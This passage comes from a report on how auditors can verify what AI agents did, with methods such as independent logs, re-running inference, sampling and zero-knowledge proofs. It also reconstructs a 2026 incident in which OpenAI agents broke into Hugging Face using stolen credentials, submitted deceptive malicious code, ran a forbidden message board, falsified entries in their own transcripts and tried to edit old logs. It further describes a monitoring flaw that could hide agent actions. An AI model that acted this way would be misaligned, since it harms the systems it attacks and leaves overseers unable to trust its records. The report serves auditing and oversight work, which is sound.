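The second writer also has to be independent of whoever the auditor distrusts. Zhao counts a mail gateway as independent if another team in the same firm runs it. That may be enough for the firm's compliance staff, but the hospital can't assume that two teams at the company won't collude. Dai and colleagues assume that the ledger's operator is honest, because an operator who rewrites both records can make them agree.

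They found a partial remedy in the copies that the model's provider keeps. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, they retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the ledger exactly. When they later tested two more agents, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls. A company that runs its own model has no outside copy, and a provider that promises to keep no data can't supply one. The copies also show only what passed between the harness and the model, so they wouldn't reveal another program reading the database directly.

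### What a second record costs

The recorder added a median delay of about one millisecond or less to each model call, which users wouldn't notice. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked. The version Dai and colleagues built used 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the recorder kept every version. The core software was about 230 lines of code. Each log format needed another 15 to 26 lines, which someone would have to update whenever a harness changed its format.

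For a hospital, the greater drawback is probably the loss of privacy, because a full ledger would be another copy of patients' results. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the auditor needs, with limits on who can see them and for how long. The hospital's database could record the agent's account, the patient number, the test and the time, but not the result. An auditor could then detect a read that the company's log left out. The auditor could also check a creatinine value in the company's log against the patient's record, which the hospital has to keep anyway.

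## Re-running or proving a recorded computation

Suppose the hospital's database shows that the kidney program read six creatinine results for patient 4071, and the company's log records the answer as "no alert". The hospital still can't tell whether the approved model produced that answer. The company might have run a cheaper model, or a fault in its software might have changed the result.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such faults. In a comparison of companies that offer the same model, Kimi K2, some companies' versions matched the reference version by only 61% to 72% in how they called tools. At Anthropic, a bug that kept its models from choosing the most likely next word went undetected for weeks.

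An auditor can check an answer only if the log contains hashes of everything that determined it: the model's weights, the full input (including any instructions the company adds), the settings and the output. A witness should hold these hashes before the company learns which answers the auditor will check. The auditor can then run the model again and compare the results, or ask the company for a mathematical proof that the model gives this output. Unlike attestation, neither method depends on secure hardware.

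### Why a re-run may not match

Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

A graphics processor (GPU) running a language model adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. Because of rounding, a different order can change the total slightly. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so if two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, and every later token is then based on different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test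 in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites another test, on 12 combinations of hardware and settings, in which reasoning models' answers to nearly every problem diverged within about 100 tokens.

Engineers can remove some of this variation by fixing the order of the additions. Keeping that order fixed regardless of how busy the chip is makes the main calculations about 20% slower, and the auditor still needs the same type of chip. According to *Vosti* (2026), two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this option, though server load is only one source of variation. *LLM-42* (2026) instead lets the model generate tokens at normal speed, then uses software to recompute them in a fixed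 order and go back wherever the two versions differ.

If a computation can be repeated exactly, disputes about it are easy to settle. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which every honest re-run gives identical output, so a single differing bit is evidence of a fault or fraud. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, so that an auditor wouldn't need the same GPU. But many companies use a mixture of chips and software, so their auditors have to accept small differences in output.

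### Telling rounding from cheating

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare the numbers a model computes internally, which carry more information than the text. Their method works like this:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the company's software finds the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer. Rounding affects large numbers less than small ones.
2. It stores their positions and values in a fingerprint of 258 bytes.
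3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the model together and computes the same numbers. This is much faster than writing the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
4. The auditor rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if their finer digits differ too much.

In honest re-runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When Ong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, at least 67 differed. The method made no errors in tests with changed models, prompts and numerical precision. However, the researchers set the limits using some of the same test results, so the method would probably make some errors elsewhere. They also expect small changes to a prompt or a model to be much harder to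 detect.

Creating the fingerprint takes the company about a quarter of a millisecond per token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used the method to check work done on untrusted computers, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the answers.

However, the method shows only that the approved model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A company could have a small model write the answer, then pass that answer through the approved model once to get a valid fingerprint.

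Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the model chose each token. Many systems give every possible token a score ℓ, add a random number *g* multiplied by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor with the same seed gets the same ones. If the log contains token *a* and the auditor's run picks token *b*, the auditor computes the gap between them:

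gap = (ℓ*b* + *T* × *gb*) − (ℓ*a* + *T* × *ga*)

The gap is zero when the tokens match, which happened for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. Rounding could explain a mismatch if the totals are 7.31 and 7.30, but almost certainly not if they are 7.31 and 2.10. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens because a slightly altered model still picks the expected token most of the time.

The researchers evaluated the method at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. With 300 tokens, it almost perfectly distinguished honest runs from runs in which the company had compressed the weights to 4 bits each. Detecting a milder compression of the model's working memory took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU, but it could when the auditor used the same set-up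 as the company.

If the kidney program answers yes or no, one answer is far too short to show that the model was slightly compressed, so the auditor would have to pool thousands of answers. A reversed answer should be easier to catch, because the gap between yes and no would be large unless the model was nearly undecided.

Fixing the seed also makes it harder to smuggle patient data out through the choice of words, because the company has little freedom to change the wording. If the company won't share its seeds, the auditor can request answers at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. But the company could then use the approved model only for those requests.

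Both methods require the model's weights. The kidney company may not want to give them to the hospital, but an auditing firm that both sides trust could do the re-runs. The firm also needs the original blood results, because the model can't run on a hash of them. The hospital could supply its own copy, and the firm could check it against the hash in the log to confirm that the company had used the same values.

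### How many answers to check

The auditor doesn't have to re-run all 40,000 answers. If a share *p* of them is false, a randomly chosen answer is honest with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of finding at least one false answer in *n* checks is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the company used a cheaper model for 1% of the answers, 300 checks would expose it with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

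| Share of false answers | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 answer in 40,000 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7% |

The size of the log hardly affects how many checks are needed. The same 300 would work as well on 40 million answers if 1% of them were false. Sampling therefore needs few checks to catch a company that cheats regularly, but it is unlikely to find a single false answer. A family that suspects a particular answer would do better to ask the auditor to check that one.

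The formula assumes that every check of a false answer detects it. If only half do, the auditor has to replace *p* with *p*/2, and the 95% falls to 78%. Checks can also flag honest answers by mistake. If this happens for 1% of honest answers, 300 checks of an honest company will produce about three false alarms. The auditor should repeat any check that flags an answer on the company's type of chip before accusing anyone.

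### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

With a proof, the company does most of the computation and can keep its weights secret. It proves that the weights with a particular hash, given a particular input and seed, produce a particular output. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of that statement.

It may seem surprising that anyone can check a long computation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a quick test for that. Suppose the company claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The auditor picks a random list of numbers *r* and checks whether

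*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the test takes about 50 million.

Proof systems for language models use more elaborate tests of this kind. The company first commits to the weights and all the intermediate results, often with a Merkle tree, and then has to answer random questions about them. Software derives the questions from the commitment, so the company can't choose convenient ones and the auditor doesn't have to be online. Lookup tables handle steps other than addition and multiplication. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the company mixes in random numbers that hide the real values.

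The proofs work on whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem but changes the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, into a version that uses only whole numbers. The two versions agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. The company would have to give its users the converted version, because the proof doesn't cover answers from the original.

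### How fast proofs have become

Solberg's system proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. Proving the tokens took 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. The proof is 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds. It covers every token of the reply, the random choices, and the point where the model stopped.

However, the proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose them completely. The system therefore suits open models better than the kidney company's private one.

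Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it works on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. One GPU can process a 1,024-token passage in about nine seconds, or about 111 tokens a second. By default, though, each proof checks only the token that follows the passage. FlashProve doesn't check random choices or detect when the company has cut a reply short. Solberg is describing a competing system, but also credits it with much smaller proofs and with machine-checked mathematics that *Sable* lacks.

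FlashProve's commitment to the weights supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services that has no such limit, because each proof hides the weights with fresh random numbers. The company commits to its weights when it publishes the model, before making any proof. Storing the commitment takes about 32 bytes per weight, or about 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights.

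These speeds are recent. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues called such proofs impractical and repeated an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens. The estimate came from multiplying the time for one proof by the number of tokens, but a single proof can cover a whole answer. Proving speed also depends on hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve, another system, took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, still described such systems as early-stage infrastructure.

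| | Re-running | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | The weights, input, output and settings | A commitment to the weights, plus the input, output and settings |
| Extra work for the company | Almost none | 41 to 50 times the original computation in Solberg's system |
| Small changes to the model | May pass as rounding | Make the proof fail |
| Model the company can use | Its ordinary one | A whole-number version |

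For the kidney program, re-running a random sample seems the better choice if the two sides can agree on an auditing firm. Proofs make more sense when the company won't show its weights to anyone, or when a single answer matters enough to justify the expense of proving it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the company commits to every intermediate result, then reveals only those along a path through the model for the auditor to check. On a model with 7 billion weights, the company's part took milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system. But the auditor checks only part of the computation and sees some of the weights.

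Verifying what an agent did also requires checking the results its tools returned. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover only the model's own computation, so a company could invent a tool's results and still prove that the model responded to them correctly. Re-running the computation has the same weakness if the auditor takes the tool results from the company's log. For blood results, the hospital can avoid this problem by checking the logged values against its own database.

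### Checking how a company trained a model

An auditor can apply the same methods to training. The company keeps a training transcript, which contains the starting weights, the order in which it used the data, the settings, and checkpoints of the weights saved during training (different from the signed checkpoints of a log). The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first, and compares the result with the second.

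*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed putting hashes of the data and checkpoints in a tree. The company would then need to reveal only the batches the auditor chose to check. The auditor would see any of the hospital's records in those batches, but not the rest of the company's data.

Hengrui Jia and others proposed a similar method, proof-of-learning, in 2021. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), its main weakness is that checking every segment means repeating the whole training, and no method of choosing segments had a formal security guarantee. One suggestion was to check the segments in which the weights changed most, but a company that knew this could presumably hide undeclared data in the others. The auditor also has to tolerate rounding differences, and this tolerance let Thudi and colleagues fake unlearning with swapped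 batches. Sending the data order to a witness before training begins would make such a forgery much harder.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) introduced proof-of-training-data, which reduces the need for re-runs. A model tends to predict data unusually well just after training on it, so the auditor tests whether each checkpoint predicts the data the company lists for the preceding segment better than data from other parts of the training. The auditor then re-runs suspicious segments. According to the paper, the full method catches all the attacks on proof-of-learning that were known at the time.

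The 2023 method is weaker against added data. If the company trains on everything it lists and also on the hospital's records, the listed data still passes the test. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the method couldn't reliably detect such additions.

Storage is another problem. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, and the costs of such a system are expected to grow in proportion to the computing power a company uses.

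Liu and Sharma's software adds an entry to a hash chain for every training step instead of storing full checkpoints. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data batch and of the model's state before and after the step. The software repeats a random 1% of the steps on the same machines soon after they happen, which largely avoids differences between chips. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

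In tests, the method almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to poison a model (plant unwanted behaviour in it). It is much less useful for finding one patient's record. If the company used undeclared data in *k* steps, the chance that the software repeats at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That chance is 95% for 300 steps but only 1% for one step, and training on patient 4071's result may take only one step.

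The method also relies on a checking program that runs on the company's machines. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the company can't alter or imitate the program. This is a strong assumption, because the company controls the machines and has a reason to cheat. Liu and Sharma's proof of security assumes a stronger, slower design in which the checking program proves its own work cryptographically.

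### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Training is much harder to prove than producing an answer, because each training step also includes computing the gradients and updating the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and large language models have thousands of times as many weights.

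Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a smaller amount of data, is more realistic to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof for a type of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. The company commits to its data and to a policy that sets, for example, which records it may use and how many from each source. If it uses a forbidden record or skips a step, the proof fails. This could suit a hospital that allowed training only on the records of patients who had agreed, provided someone checked that the committed data was labeled correctly.

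Liang and colleagues have the company prove how well its finished model predicts test data, rather than prove how it was trained. The company commits to the model before the auditor chooses the data, so it can't train the model for the test. They estimate that the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up measurements of separate operations on artificial data to get these times, so a complete proof for a real model might take longer.

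This shows only how the finished model performs, although Liang and colleagues present it as a proof of training. They suggest that an auditor could use the model's score on one record as a sign that the model had memorised it. This is membership inference again, and proving that the score is correct doesn't make the test reliable.

### Other runs and other copies

A valid proof or a matching re-run shows that one computation took place as recorded. The company could still have run the same blood results through a second model that it didn't log, perhaps to predict which patients would be expensive to insure. It could also have trained two models and given the auditor an accurate transcript for only one of them.

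*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to look for unreported training. The company's chips would occasionally record part of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would check the records from a sample of chips. The company would have to produce a valid training transcript for each record. If it had secretly trained a second model on the hospital's data, it would have no honest transcript to show. The method would require modified chips or specially built data centres, and inspectors with access to them.

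It also wouldn't prevent or reveal copying. The company can save the blood results to another disk before it runs the approved model, and the proof will still be valid. Copying a file takes almost no computing power and involves no weights, so the records from the chips wouldn't reveal it either.

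## How people use the records to judge what a system did

Suppose the hospital has the company's log, its own database's record of every reading and the results of 300 re-runs. It still has to decide whether the company did what it promised, which is hard if the promise was vague.

### Making a promise checkable

Zhao takes the example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them to people. The firm promises that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this as it stands, because the promise doesn't say what counts as approval, which period it covers or which records would settle the matter. Zhao fills in these details before looking at any evidence:

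| Element | Zhao's version |
|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must approve a permission before the email goes out, and the permission must name the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Scope | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of permissions, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
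| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish that one email broke the policy; supported if the delivery log is complete and every email in it complied; otherwise undecidable |

Agreeing on this in advance prevents both sides from changing the standard once they have seen the evidence.

The new claim is narrower than the promise. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows a single approval for a batch of documents going to the same recipient. A patient might care most about the emails without attachments, since an agent can type a blood result into the body of one. The hospital should help word the claim, because a company that words it alone can choose one that is easy to pass.

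### One claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao then applies the rule to five sets of evidence about the March emails. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and did not run an agent to produce them.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which let it email anyone and include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | An email on which all three logs agree | This email met the policy |
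| C | An email that someone confirmed in the agent's chat window, with no permission in the server's complete log | The March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email with no permission in the agent's log, sent in an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A valid signed log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The settings in state A show what the agent could do, but not what it did in March. In state B, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery a second later with the same attachment hash. These records account for one email, and the auditor has to match every other delivery in the same way to support the claim for the whole month.

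In State C, a single email contradicts the claim. The person who clicked "confirm" may well have wanted to send it, but the agent's own software recorded the click, and the policy requires a permission from the server. The verdict doesn't show what the person understood or who is legally responsible.

In state D, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. The permission may have existed, so Zhao would not call the email a violation. The auditor would report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

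This is logically sound, but it gives a dishonest firm a reason to lose logs, because "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened, but doesn't answer the question. The hospital could settle this in its contract, for example by charging the company for every reading it can't account for.

State E doesn't show who sent the fourth email. Even a complete log of permissions can't show this, but a gateway that recorded which program sent each email could.

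The method remains untested. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take. Without such a test, it is hard to know how many real claims would be undecidable.

### Checking millions of readings

A person can match a month of emails by hand, but a hospital's log can contain millions of entries. Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents, because staff sometimes need a record they aren't normally allowed to see. Many systems let them open it if they give a reason, and someone is supposed to review these exceptions later.

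In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined a month of logs from hospitals in central Norway. Staff used an exception to the access rules to open the records of 54% of the patients in the log, and 43% of the system's users used it. They concluded that this was too common to count as exceptional. Many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases or uninformative, so reviewers had little information for judging whether the access was justified.

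The same could easily happen to an agent's log. If Dr Shah has to approve each of 200 readings, she will probably stop reading the requests, and the log will fill with meaningless approvals. Zhao makes a similar argument for approving a limited batch of actions at once.

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, proposed having software explain the ordinary accesses so that people can concentrate on the rest. It works roughly like this:

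1. The software takes an entry, for example that Dr Shah opened patient 4071's record.
2. It searches the hospital's other data for a connection between them, such as an appointment.
3. If the connection fits a common pattern, the software attaches it to the entry as an explanation.
4. It leaves the unexplained entries for a person to review.

The software finds the common patterns in the data, so nobody has to write them all. It also identifies which staff usually treat the same patients, because a nurse may have no appointment with patient 4071 but work with a doctor who does.

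In data from the University of Michigan's hospitals, the method explained over 94% of accesses. Fabbri later founded Maize Analytics to sell this kind of software to hospitals.

In a log with a million entries, the unexplained 6% would still be 60,000 entries, so reviewers would have to rank or sample them. An explanation also shows only that the access had a plausible reason. A doctor who has an appointment with a patient on Tuesday could open the patient's record on Monday to satisfy a friend's curiosity, and the software would still count that access as explained.

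When the kidney agent reads a patient's results, the obvious explanation is a doctor's request. If Dr Shah asked about patient 4071 and the agent also read patient 2210's results, software could flag the second access immediately. The hospital would need to be careful with broad requests, though, because "Find out why creatinine is rising on this ward" would explain the agent reading almost any patient's results there.

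### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

Investigators rarely get to choose in advance what is recorded. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the people who studied the intrusion had to use whatever records the agents and the two companies' systems had left.

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran AI models over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out their order, find the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. At that point, Hugging Face knew much about what the attacker had done but did not know which model was behind it.

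Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, gives a technical timeline of the intrusion. An accompanying replay sorts the 17,613 recovered actions, dated 9 to 13 July, into about 6,280 groups. Some of the evidence came from logs the agents had left on an outside machine they used as a base, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*.

Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack, and OpenAI had the records of its own agents, but for a while nobody connected them. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI finished its own investigation and then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until then. If the two companies hadn't had those credentials in common, identifying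 the attacker might have taken much longer.

A third record came from a threat-monitoring service that had been watching public repositories on Hugging Face. The agents had stored working files in two of them. The *SC Media* article, written by the people who ran the service, reports that the service listed 544 of these files and retrieved 510. The files cover less than nine hours of an intrusion that lasted about 108, but they include the agents' tools, stolen files and some of the output from the agents' commands. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wrote this record, so it is a useful check on both companies' accounts, though only for a small part of the intrusion.

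The records of actions were less useful for establishing motive. In a timeline passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the solutions to a test. Investigators who later read the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face didn't have, thought most of the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. That finding is uncertain because it relies on an AI model's analysis of 100 agents, which the investigators had no time to check closely, and because the written reasoning may not reliably show what drove the agents.

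### Six days inside OpenAI

Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood does AI safety research. The researchers' report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, but it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. By the end, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also had over 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised and weren't supposed to have. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

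The repeat visits greatly changed the findings. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had sent them. OpenAI then repeated the test with a larger sample, found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and responded by providing a much larger set.

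The researchers repeated the test on the final set, using 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely sender of another six. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts still had small gaps, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset and wiped recent entries.

The hospital could use the same test on the kidney company. It would pick 100 readings at random from its own database and look for each in the company's log. If 3% of readings were missing from the log, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

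### Missing times and false entries

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They spread the other actions evenly between these moments. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:20, with 40 steps in between, they would date the twentieth step to 10:10.

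To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the known times were often close together. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

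This was accurate enough to show how the attack grew from hour to hour, but not to check a rule about approvals. In Zhao's state B, the approval came three seconds before the email, so an auditor whose times could be off by 12 seconds couldn't tell which came first. Recording the time of each action would have avoided the problem.

In about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 in total, the agent had also made the record of some action differ from what really happened. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Their count is probably low, because the search missed some cases they found in other ways.

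As far as their written reasoning shows, the agents wanted to look honest to an automated scorer, not to fool investigators. They believed such a scorer would read their transcripts and mark them down for cheating, but OpenAI wasn't using one. Some agents also tried to delete or edit old entries, though Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any succeeded.

This is strong evidence that operators shouldn't rely on a record the agent can influence. The message board provided some independent evidence of what the agents had done, but the agents wrote that too. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained control of some of the infrastructure behind it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but can't rule it out.

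### AI models as readers of logs

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million, the full set would contain roughly a billion words, and one person reading eight hours a day would need more than 30 working years to read it. Wijk and colleagues therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access.

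The researchers ran twelve searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as joining the attack or altering a transcript. The model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then studied the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and the researchers read selected passages themselves. One search, for agents that considered warning a human about what was happening, found between three and six, none of which gave a warning. People could hardly have found such rare cases by reading that much text themselves.

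But the model made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the false entries. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers didn't have time to read much of what some searches returned. Greenblatt later wrote that the output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

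The model's analyses also tended to favor the agents. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. One copy of the model wrote up the incident without making clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had another copy review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous", The Indian Express reports in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

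About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model that reviewed the records, which is another reason for caution. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to protect those agents, but they doubt they would have noticed. An auditor should probably use a model from a different company where possible, although models from different companies can still miss the same things.

These weaknesses matter more when a model reports no violations than when it reports one. If it reports that the kidney agent read an HIV test without permission, a person can open the entry and check, but checking a report of no such readings means repeating the search. In controlled tests, models have both missed altered logs and flagged unaltered ones as suspect, so a report of no violations should count for little unless someone has measured how often the model misses them. The hospital could do this by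 planting a few forbidden readings of invented patients' records and seeing how many the model reports.

An auditor also needs a model that will do the work. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off. A hospital that ran an open model on its own machines would also keep patients' data in the building.

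### Who gets to see the records

OpenAI decided which questions the investigation covered. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company to investigate seven, on topics such as the order of events, the agents' reasoning and whether the agents had hidden anything. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

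OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues had quoted the agents' raw reasoning over 100 times in the private version, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations. However, the two sides had agreed that the researchers could say whether the cuts removed anything important. The researchers write in the report that the cuts did not, except where noted.

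*The Indian Express* criticised these terms, saying OpenAI had limited the investigation to a single week and the researchers to a few days. The agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from its last week. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers into its offices. The newspaper also noted that OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the full two months, though in less depth.

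Wijk and colleagues were more positive. They said OpenAI had been very forthcoming, and it did hand over the extra transcripts that exposed the gaps in the first set. But they also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and it shows how an auditor can feel pressure when a company can decline to invite anyone next time.

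METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations or review them thoroughly. METR also wants them to be able to run the models and study the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The training data could help explain why the agents behaved as they did, which the July transcripts alone can't do.

Researchers can get wider access without the public learning more. In a separate trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. With access to internal code and documents, they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while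 the public got a broad summary. This time the researchers couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

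*Mother Jones* objects that OpenAI can still withhold information for security or commercial reasons and choose which staff Apollo interviews. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these terms come from Apollo's own announcement. *thezvi* welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

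Anthropic has made a similar promise and chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first assessor. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That rule seems sensible because a firm with a large contract to lose has a reason to go easy on its client.

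The hospital is in a stronger position than these assessors if it acts before it signs the contract. Zhao advises buyers to ask whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain the records. The hospital should also insist that its auditor can choose which entries to examine, because a company that selects them could leave out important ones, even by accident. The right to say publicly that the company withheld something is also worth copying from Apollo's agreement.

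## Retention, erasure and the law on AI logs

An auditor with the right to see the company's records still can't check any that the company has deleted. A family may not ask about a missed kidney injury until years later, so the company needs to keep the log for years. But the log may contain the blood results whose use it records, and the longer the company keeps them, the more chances someone has to steal or misuse them.

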